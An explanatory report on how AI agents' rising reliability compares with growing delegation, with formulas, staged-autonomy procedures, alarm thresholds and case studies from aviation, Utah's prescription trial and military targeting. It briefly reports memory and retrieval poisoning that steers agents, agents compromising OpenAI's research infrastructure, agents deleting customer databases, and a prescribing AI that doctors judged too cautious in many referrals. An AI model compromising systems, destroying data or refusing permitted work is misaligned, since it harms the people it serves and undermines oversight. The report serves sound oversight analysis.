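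Attackers may be able to influence an agent without writing to it directly. Pan and colleagues cite research in which material planted in an agent's memory, or in documents it retrieves, steered what it did later. They recommend that anyone who claims a system is reliable state which hostile conditions the claim covers.

Sudden failures that share a source or an odd wording, with no change to the model, suggest an attack. The company should then measure how much effort skilled testers need to find an input that fools the agent. Fixing the inputs they find helps only if the next one is much harder to find, so the company should also restrict what the agent can do in response to text from outsiders. If a customer's message can never trigger a deletion without approval, it matters much less how often the right wording would fool the agent.

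### Harm with no component in error

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents in complex systems come from interactions between parts that each work as designed. Counting component failures can miss these accidents. On this view, a system is safe when something enforces the limits that keep it out of danger.

Suppose sales staff follow their instructions and mark a customer as inactive after a year without orders. The agent then archives the customer's records, as its job requires, and a storage program deletes archived files after 90 days to save space. If the customer comes back after 18 months, their records are gone. The agent's error rate on these jobs is zero, so the formula gives zero harm, and a million more test jobs would not reveal the problem.

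Pan and colleagues give a similar example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Waymo's failure during the San Francisco blackout also partly fits this account. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service earlier. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars.

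Nobody can measure the rate of design errors like these by testing the agent, although in hindsight somebody made one in each case, and the formula would have worked if it had counted them. The most likely sign of such errors is customer complaints about jobs that passed every audit. To find them earlier, the company has to start from the harm it wants to prevent. For example, it might require that no program delete a customer's only record while the customer could still ask for it, and then check what enforces that rule at every step from the sales desk to the storage program.

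### Harms that fall on different people

Suppose a thousand customers each spend 12 minutes re-entering an address, and one small business spends 200 hours rebuilding its records from paper. Both add up to 200 hours, but most people would not consider them equally bad. The total also doesn't show who gains and who is harmed. The company keeps the $83,000 from ending approvals, while its customers may bear much of the $40,000 in harm.

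In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) objects that weighing total risks against total benefits disregards the people involved. A factory's benefits to a whole country may outweigh the damage its pollution does to health, but its neighbours suffer all the damage and receive only a small share of the benefits. Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which only a strong enough reason can override. With few exceptions, that reason should be that the exposed person benefits.

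Taken strictly, this would rule out much of ordinary life, since every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk without asking them. It is more practical as a test of particular decisions. The company can ask whether the customers whose data the agent might lose also benefit from the agent, for example through lower prices or faster corrections. If they don't, the company can compensate them for losses or let them refuse.

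Some harms are also hard to measure in the same unit. If the agent sends a customer's address to someone the customer is hiding from, money saved elsewhere doesn't make up for the breach. Kaplan and Garrick suggest keeping different kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost property, on separate axes instead of converting them into one number. The company can report privacy breaches separately from financial losses. It can also break both down by customer group, since the total can fall while one group's losses rise.

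### When the formula is good enough

The formula is most accurate when losses are frequent, small and independent. If a company averages 200 such losses a year, at $1,000 each, the yearly total will usually be within about 15% of $200,000. Unlike a limit line, the formula also gives the same total however the company groups its systems.

Ranking options requires less accuracy than predicting harm. If the company misjudges the cost of a loss by a factor of ten, its estimates for two agents doing the same work will both be off by that factor, and the better agent will still rank higher. An agent that makes half as many errors in every group of actions is better whatever the errors cost, as long as both agents have the same permissions and similar joint failures. The ranking becomes unreliable when one option makes a new kind of disaster possible. For example, an agent that cuts ordinary losses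 from two a year to one would save an estimated $20,000 a year, but if it needs permission to change the backups, it might expose the company to the $40 million loss.

### When to limit the worst case instead

A limit on the worst case is the better rule when a single event could do damage that the company or its customers could not recover from, and nobody can show that the event is rare enough. Attackers and joint failures make its rarity harder to show, because ordinary tests provide little evidence about either. The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures is a limit of this kind, and Rabanser and colleagues' hard constraint on safety is similar.

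Setting the limit takes care, because small errors can add up before anyone notices. Suppose the company could survive a loss of $1 million, each lost record costs $50, and a guard program stops the agent from deleting more than 20 records in one action. If the agent takes 800 risky actions a day, a misunderstanding that affects all of them could destroy 16,000 records a day, a loss of $800,000. If staff might take five working days to notice, the loss could reach $4 million. The company would have to lower the limit to five records per action or make sure someone notices within a day.

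Limits also delay legitimate work, because any job above the limit has to wait for a person, and a rule that considered only the worst imaginable outcome would forbid almost everything. TU Delft describes an approach to Dutch flood defences that combines a limit on the risk to each person, a limit on large accidents, and a comparison of costs and benefits. The defences must be strong enough to meet the strictest of these three requirements. In its worked example, the strictest is the limit for each person where a flood would kill up to ten people, and the limit on large accidents where it would kill many more.

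The company can likewise cap the largest possible loss, limit the risk to any one customer, and use the harm formula for the remaining risk. The cap also makes the formula more reliable, because the average no longer depends on losses far larger than any the company has seen.

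## Comparing the growth of reliability with the growth of delegation

Capping the size of each loss doesn't limit the number of losses. That number depends on how much work managers give the agent and how often its errors get past the safeguards. Both change over time, so an agent that meets the target this year can miss it next year even if it hasn't become less reliable.

### The growth condition

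In the harm formula, the error rate multiplied by the share of errors neither caught nor undone gives the rate of unrecovered errors. Yearly harm is that rate times exposure times consequence, so from one year to the next

**change in harm = change in exposure × change in consequence × change in the rate of unrecovered errors**

where each change is a factor, such as 2 for a doubling. Harm falls only if the product is below 1, which means that the rate of unrecovered errors has to fall faster than exposure times consequence grows.

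Suppose exposure times consequence doubles every six months and the rate of unrecovered errors halves every year. In a year the first grows by a factor of 4 and the second shrinks to a half, so harm doubles. For the database company, with all the growth in workload and the cost of a loss still $20,000, the figures would be:

| Time | Risky actions a year | Unrecovered losses per million actions | Losses a year | Yearly harm |
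|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200,000 | 10 | 2 | $40,000 |
| After 1 year | 800,000 | 5 | 4 | $80,000 |
| After 2 years | 3.2 million | 2.5 | 8 | $160,000 |
| After 3 years | 12.8 million | 1.25 | 16 | $320,000 |

To keep harm constant, the rate of unrecovered errors would have to halve every six months, which means adding one nine of reliability every 20 months. That matches the fast end of Karpathy's estimate for Tesla, which is one nine every 20 to 30 months. At one nine every 30 months, harm would still grow by about 60% a year.

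The company can gain from delegating more even if harm rises. In the first year of the table, the saving from ending approvals would grow from $83,000 to about $330,000, while harm would grow by only $40,000.

### Why the target moves

In METR's latest figures, time horizons double every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent with a horizon ten times as long fails about a tenth as often on any fixed short task. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would fail 1.7% of one-hour tasks, and a year later it would fail 0.17% of them.

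An agent that fails 1.7% of one-hour tasks might improve until it fails a tenth as often per hour of work. If people respond by giving it ten-hour tasks, it will still fail 1.7% of them, and each failure will probably do more damage. The people who assign the work can still truthfully say that the agent has become much more reliable per hour.

The tenfold figure is also probably too high for fixed tasks. If the risk of failure per unit of time falls as a task goes on, as in the curves that Hamilton fitted, the same rise in horizon cuts failures on short tasks by a factor of only 4 to 8. Progress on real work may be slower still. Naam reports that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from extrapolating METR's test results.

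People hand over longer tasks as agents improve. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 70% of individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had requested at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 26% had requested one that would take more than eight hours. The share requesting tasks of more than eight hours had grown fastest, from a low base. A language model estimated these times, and a single long request was enough for a user to count, so the figures don't show whether the typical task has grown as fast as the horizon.

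### How much more people are delegating

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops or the user interrupts. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

That increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that it came partly from users trusting the tool more and trying more ambitious work, and not only from better models. Delegation can therefore grow while reliability stays the same, as it also does when users gain experience and turn off approvals.

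In Anthropic's wider customer traffic, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The study doesn't show whether actions are becoming more consequential, because it estimated the share that were irreversible, 0.8%, only once. Even if that share stays the same, irreversible actions will increase in proportion to total actions. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. A later Anthropic study, with data up to April 2026, reports average use of 20 hours a week. It also found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

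Delegation has grown even faster at OpenAI. Until June 2026, the research staff's agents ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, so the ratio had more than tripled in about two and a half months. This left the staff less than a third as much time to supervise each hour of agent work.

OpenAI found that AI success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of every length it measured, but people still needed to supervise the AI. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

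### Failures counted against work done

None of these figures shows whether total harm is rising, because that requires a count of failures as well as of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this kind for AI agents. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The developers reached it ten months later, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

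He and colleagues counted reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools. At April 2026 levels of use, they estimated that a developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests and that this work led to 1.4 times as many reverts, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth. The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests, and the share that were reverts fell only slightly, so its total number of reverts probably more than doubled.

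Pull requests had also become longer. Reverts per line of code changed fell by more than a third. Measuring reverts per line makes the improvement in reliability look larger, but the number of reverts is the same.

Self-driving cars show the same pattern in the IIHS data for Waymo:

| Measure | Work done | Failures per unit of work | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts per developer, with AI compared with before | 1.8 times | 22% lower | 1.4 times |
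| Reportable Waymo crashes, 2024 compared with 2023 | 4.4 times | 33% lower | 2.9 times |

In both cases, the system became more reliable but total failures rose. Waymo's cars crash less often than the human drivers they replace, so the rise in their crashes doesn't mean the roads became more dangerous. The growth condition covers only the harm that a system itself causes. The net effect is that harm minus the harm people would have caused doing the same work. Much of the developers' extra code would not otherwise have been written, so there were fewer human errors to subtract.

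Reverts are an imperfect measure of harm because they count only the errors that somebody noticed and undid. Their number can fall because developers make fewer errors or because they notice fewer. At this company, the number of people reviewing code grew 1.5 times while pull requests grew 3.1 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

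*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in a separate set of pull requests. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes with no detectable use of AI, so reviewers were commenting less on both kinds of changes.

Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold in He and colleagues' data, faster than pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones introduced by AI. Developers were no more likely than expected to follow an AI-written change with a fix, which is mildly reassuring. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they had no data on outages or other incidents and could not rule out more gradual damage.

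### Targets in Iran

A strike on the wrong target can't be undone, so only a check beforehand can help. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the American-Israeli war on Iran. At that pace, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about one wrong strike a day. If an analyst needs two hours to check a target properly, checking 1,000 would take 250 analysts a full eight-hour shift, though they may be able to do much of this before a war starts.

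On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Erfan, who writes a partisan newsletter, was summarising a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Those officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

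The causes remain in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, while retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

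These accounts can all be true. If the records still listed the school as a military site, the software could have processed them correctly, and an officer who relied on the same records could have approved the strike. That would be a common-cause failure, and the officer's approval would have added little protection.

The strike can't show whether AI made targeting less accurate. That would require knowing how many of the other targets were wrong, and how often analysts chose wrong targets when they worked more slowly. But if the officials' account is right, the military cut the staff who might have caught errors while relying more on a system that let it strike faster. Both changes raise expected harm even if the error rate per target stays the same.

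### The case that capability brings reliability

Optimists expect more capable agents to make fewer errors and to help catch the rest. METR's trend implies that failures on a fixed set of short tasks fall several-fold each year. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Checking can improve too. In Anthropic's test, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Software also doesn't get tired, so the share of errors it catches need not fall when it has a hundred times as many actions to check. Agents can also limit themselves by stopping to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

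Anthropic also argues that delegation lags behind what models can handle. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, but even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures task difficulty and the second measures running time. The gap is also a poor measure of the safety margin, because a 50% chance of success is far too low for most unsupervised work, and reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy on benchmarks that measure it separately.

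### The case that use expands until failures hurt

Pessimists expect people to use up each gain in reliability by delegating more. This could happen even if everyone decides sensibly. Suppose that letting the agent act alone saves an amount s per action, that a share r of actions leads to an unrecovered loss, and that each loss costs C. Delegating is worthwhile as long as r × C is less than s, so

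**largest loss worth risking = s ÷ r**

For the database company, skipping an approval saves about 42 cents. At one unrecovered loss in 100,000 actions, the company should delegate any action where a loss would cost less than about $42,000. If the agent gains a nine, reducing losses to one in a million actions, that limit rises to $420,000. An action right at the limit has an expected loss of 42 cents in both cases, so the riskiest delegated actions are no safer on average, and the company now delegates more high-stakes actions.

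This is efficient if the company knows the failure rate and pays for the losses itself. But people often judge an agent by their experience with it, which reveals little about rare failures. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a year on large accounts and causes no losses for three years, its manager can still hardly tell whether it causes a loss once in 100,000 actions or once in a million.

In several cases, companies and governments have added limits only after something went wrong. Replit and Railway changed their products after agents deleted customers' databases. US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The command also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, so part of its response to a failure was to delegate more of the checking.

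On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The response shows that even a company whose use of agents is growing very fast can cut back quickly, although the breach was not the kind of ordinary mistake the database company is counting.

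Exposure is hard to limit because restricting one system may move much of the work to others, which helps only if those are safer. On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for this kind of training fell by 59% for Astra-class models, but rose enough for other models to offset about 85% of the drop.

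These cases are weaker evidence than they look. Companies that kept delegation within safe limits would have no incidents to report, so the public record over-represents those that didn't.

### Which uses each case fits

The optimistic case fits work whose volume doesn't depend on how good the AI is. A state has to calculate food benefits for roughly the same number of households each year, however accurate its AI system is. If the system makes half as many errors and staff catch the same share, about half as many households get the wrong amount. The state could still cancel out that improvement by dismissing the staff who check the results.

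It also fits work that a program can check easily. According to Newsroom America, training by trial and reward has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In programming, the errors that get through are often small and show up soon, so a team that delegates too much can notice and cut back before they do much damage. The total may rise for a while without becoming disastrous, as it probably did at He and colleagues' company.

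The pessimistic case fits work that can grow almost without limit, where failures are rare and severe and harm people other than those delegating it. Military targeting has all of these features. People learn that they should delegate less from a failure that can't be undone and may be the first one anybody notices. Anthropic expects that people may come to trust agents more slowly in law, medicine and finance, because checking the output there can take as much expertise as producing it. That would slow delegation, but the difficulty of checking could also lead busy people to stop doing it.

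The database agent falls between these. The number of duplicate records and wrong addresses depends on how many customers the company has, so the agent's present workload is unlikely to quadruple in a year. Faster growth would come from new kinds of work, such as billing records, where losses do more harm and nobody has yet measured the agent's error rate. Suppose a better model cuts the overall rate of unrecovered losses to a fifth, and managers respond by doubling the workload and adding billing, which triples the average harm per loss. Yearly harm then rises by 20% (2 × 3 ÷ 5 = 1.2), even though the agent is five times as reliable.

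## Extending autonomy in stages and taking it back

If managers double the agent's workload and add billing records in the same month, and losses then rise, they won't know which change caused the increase. The company can avoid this by extending the agent's autonomy one step at a time, and it can decide before each step what would lead it to reduce that autonomy again.

### A procedure for the database agent

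1. Define the operating domain. The company lists the jobs, customers, tables and tools the agent may handle, and a program that the agent can't alter refuses everything else.
2. Run the agent with approval of every risky action, and record each error it proposes, including those the administrator blocks.
3. Write down the evidence needed for the next stage before collecting it. The requirements should rise with autonomy, as Rabanser and colleagues advise.
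4. Widen one dimension at a time, such as the types of action, the kinds of customer or the volume of work.
5. After each change, watch the rate of losses and the rate of errors that the safeguards stop.
6. Decide in advance what will trigger a withdrawal, who can order it and which stage the agent returns to. If the administrator has moved to another job, the company may be unable to bring back approvals quickly.

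For the database agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Risky actions the agent takes alone | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A working backup that the agent can't reach |
| 2 | Reversible changes to routine accounts | 1,500 different jobs with no error, and a drill showing that at most 10% of errors do lasting harm |
| 3 | Also changes to routine accounts that are costly to reverse | Three months at stage 2 with no alarm, and a drill with errors of this kind |
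| 4 | Also changes to complex accounts | The stage 2 test, repeated on jobs from complex accounts |

A person still approves irreversible actions at every stage. Autonomy can also be withdrawn in part. Pan and colleagues recommend scaling the response to the severity of the risk, from extra logging, to pausing the agent or asking a person to confirm, to isolating the whole system.

### Twin-engine airplanes over oceans

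Regulators followed a similar procedure when they let twin-engine airliners fly long ocean routes. These airplanes can fly on one engine, but they have to reach an airport before that engine also stops. American airlines need special approval for any route that takes a twin-engine airplane more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport at its one-engine speed, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). The approval programme, known as ETOPS, began in 1985 (FAA, 2003).

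Approval depends on how often the engines shut down in flight. The rate is a 12-month average for all airplanes worldwide with the same airframe and engine combination. The FAA sets a limit of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport. Defense Daily gives the limit for 180 minutes as 0.02, and reports that the fleet's rate had reached 0.01 by the time the Boeing 777 had selective approval for 207 minutes.

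These limits make it possible to estimate the risk of losing both engines:

**chance per flight ≈ (engine-hours × shutdown rate) × (diversion time × shutdown rate)**

The first bracket is the chance that one engine stops, and the second is the chance that the other stops before the airplane lands. For an eight-hour flight, assuming that the first engine always stops at the farthest permitted point and that the two failures are independent, the results are:

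| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on a flight |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 (limit) | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 (limit) | 1 in 52 million |
| 207 minutes | 0.01 (achieved) | 1 in 180 million |

Between the first two rows, the permitted distance from an airport grew by half while the risk fell to about a quarter, so reliability improved faster than exposure grew. Contaminated fuel, or the same maintenance mistake on both engines, would violate the assumption that the engines fail independently and make the true risk much higher.

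Nobody could have measured the chance of a double shutdown directly, but single shutdowns are common enough to count. The FAA normally requires 250,000 engine-hours of experience, during which an engine type at the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have about five shutdowns. Authority can also be extended in small steps. The FAA offers a 138-minute authority, 15% beyond 120 minutes, and an airline moving up to it must train its maintenance, dispatch and flight staff in the differences.

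The rules also cover engines that become less reliable. Under section 121.374 of the US airline regulations, an airline with 180-minute approval must look for common causes if its rate exceeds 0.03 and report to the regulator within 30 days. This threshold is higher than the 0.02 needed for approval, so a slightly unlucky year is less likely to trigger a review.

A company with an AI agent has a harder task than an airline, because a pilot always notices an engine shutdown, but an agent's wrong deletion may go unnoticed for months.

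### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's trial of Doctronic, the AI service that renews prescriptions, also has a defined domain and three stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets the AI renew medicines on a fixed list for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list includes antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as aspirin and vitamin D. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

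Under the agreement, the first stage covers 250 patients in total, and doctors review their renewals before they go to the pharmacy. The second stage covers the next 1,000 patients, and after that doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic and Medical Economics (2026) instead reported 250 reviews for each class of drug, which would be much stricter. With only 250 patients in total, doctors might see many of the roughly 190 medicines once or not at all before the second stage.

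By the rule of three, 250 reviews with no serious error would support the claim that the serious error rate is below 1.2%, and 1,250 would support a limit of 0.24%. The reviews can therefore reveal common faults, but not a mistake that badly harms one patient in several thousand. The monthly sample is even worse at finding rare errors. If the AI made ten serious errors in a year, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

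The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required values for these measures. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the AI must show "consistent safety" before the second stage. Without a required value, the state and the company could disagree about whether the same results justify proceeding. The provisions for withdrawal are stronger, since either side can end the agreement at any time, and it expires after 12 months unless the state grants a single extension of up to a year.

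The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases where doctors disagreed with the AI as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is the right comparison for a human baseline, but the slides give no figures. The state also removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation.

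In its application, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The trial tested a different task, renewals, and agreement there was 91%.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the trial, arguing that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Agreement rates might not reveal this harm, because the reviewing doctor judges one renewal from the information the AI has gathered. The trial agreement reduces this risk by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. The state refused to suspend the trial because doctors were still approving every renewal, a reason that will no longer apply once the second stage begins. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your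 prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, though the company expected to automate fully soon.

### Error budgets

Companies that run large websites often use an error budget, a method that Google's engineers popularised, to decide when to pause new releases. Suppose a company promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed and handles 10 million a month. Its budget is 10,000 failed requests a month. Developers can release new features until they have used up the budget, and then they stop and work on reliability until the service is back within it.

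An error budget works well when failures are frequent, small and similar. If a service averages 10,000 independent failures a month, chance alone moves the total by only about 1%, so exceeding the budget by 10% almost certainly means something has changed. An unused budget shows that the team can take more risk.

A budget of two unrecovered losses a year gives the database company much less information. An agent that averages exactly two a year would still have none in about one year out of seven, so managers who loosened the limits in December because the budget was unused could be mistaking luck for safety. A budget also makes no sense for a loss that would ruin the company, since no number of months without one would make up for it.

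### Setting the alarm

The company needs a count of losses that an agent on target would rarely reach. If losses are independent and average two a year, the chance of exactly k losses is

**e^(−2) × 2^k ÷ k!**

The chances of zero to five losses add up to 98.3%, which leaves about 1.7% for six or more. An alarm at the sixth loss would therefore be false in about one year in 60. But it would also miss many real problems:

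| Alarm at | False alarm in a year, agent on target | Alarm within a year if the rate has doubled | Alarm within a year if the rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 losses | 32% | 76% | 94% |
| 4 losses | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| 5 losses | 5% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 losses | 1.7% | 21% | 55% |

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a false alarm brings back approvals for two months, which costs about $14,000 in staff time, and a missed tripling of the loss rate continues for another year, which costs an extra $80,000. Setting the alarm at four losses instead of six adds about $1,700 a year in false alarms if the agent is on target, and saves about $24,000 if the rate has tripled. The earlier alarm is worth having if managers think there is at least a 7% chance that the rate has tripled. Staff also start to ignore alarms when too many are false.

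Losses that come in clusters also cause false alarms. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving test cars left autonomous mode. For two of the four companies, the monthly counts varied two to three times as much as independent events would. If the database losses varied twice as much as independent losses would, the chance of six or more losses in a good year would rise from 1.7% to about 6%. Counting affected jobs instead of lost records would remove some of this clustering.

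Tracking events that are more frequent than losses gives an earlier warning. If the guard program normally blocks 30 of every 100,000 actions, it blocks about 15 a quarter. An alarm set at 24 blocks a quarter would go off in about 2% of quarters when the rate hadn't changed, but would catch a doubling within one quarter 89% of the time. Losses might not have doubled along with the blocks, so the alarm should lead to an investigation before anyone withdraws autonomy.

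Some events, such as any attempt to reach the backups or a repeat of a failure the company thought it had fixed, should stop the agent at once, whatever the count. California similarly barred Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes, without waiting for an injury. The stage the agent returns to must also be safer than the one it leaves. Human reviewers caught few dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so stopping the type of job that caused the losses may work better than bringing back approvals.

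### When the supplier replaces the model

Evidence about the old model doesn't automatically apply to the new one, but the ETOPS rules offer a compromise. The FAA may accept fewer than 250,000 engine-hours if the applicant has relevant experience with another airplane, but a significant part of the total must come from the airplane that needs approval. The database company can likewise count some of the old model's record if it also tests the new one.

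Besides rerunning its earlier tests, the company can have the new model draft actions on live jobs while the old model does the work, so that staff can examine every difference between the two. It should also plant known errors again, based on the new model's mistakes, because the company's checks may catch fewer of them. It needs to repeat the recovery drill only for new kinds of error, or if the tools, permissions or backups have changed.

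After switching to a new version of the model, the company should return the agent to an earlier stage and restart the count of losses from zero. It should also ask the supplier for a version that won't change without warning, and keep the old version available in case the new one does worse.

### Pressure to expand after a quiet period

By the rule of three, a year without a loss is compatible with a true rate of up to three losses a year, which is above the target of two. Managers will still be tempted to give the agent more work after such a year. If the company wanted ten times the workload with the same two losses a year, it would need to show that the agent causes no more than one loss per million actions. That would take three million actions without a loss, or 15 years of the agent's present work. The company would therefore need more tests on copies, better safeguards or a higher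 tolerance for losses.

Utah has expanded its programme quickly. In October 2026 it approved an AI from Nolla Health that will write first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Three new trials could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had warned of such "scope creep" in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, though she considered most of Doctronic's medicines low risk. The new trials rely on more than Doctronic's record. Nolla's has three stages of physician review, and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

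Mello also worries that vendors can change a tool after its approval with less scrutiny than it first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's AI referred 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. The company told Fierce Healthcare that it can tune the system to approve more requests, while the state says it is in no hurry. If the AI approved all the requests it had referred too cautiously, its approvals would rise from 72% of requests to about 81%. About one in nine approvals would then be of a kind it used to refer, and the earlier agreement rate would not cover them. Utah could treat the change as a new stage and have a doctor check each of these renewals before it goes to the pharmacy.
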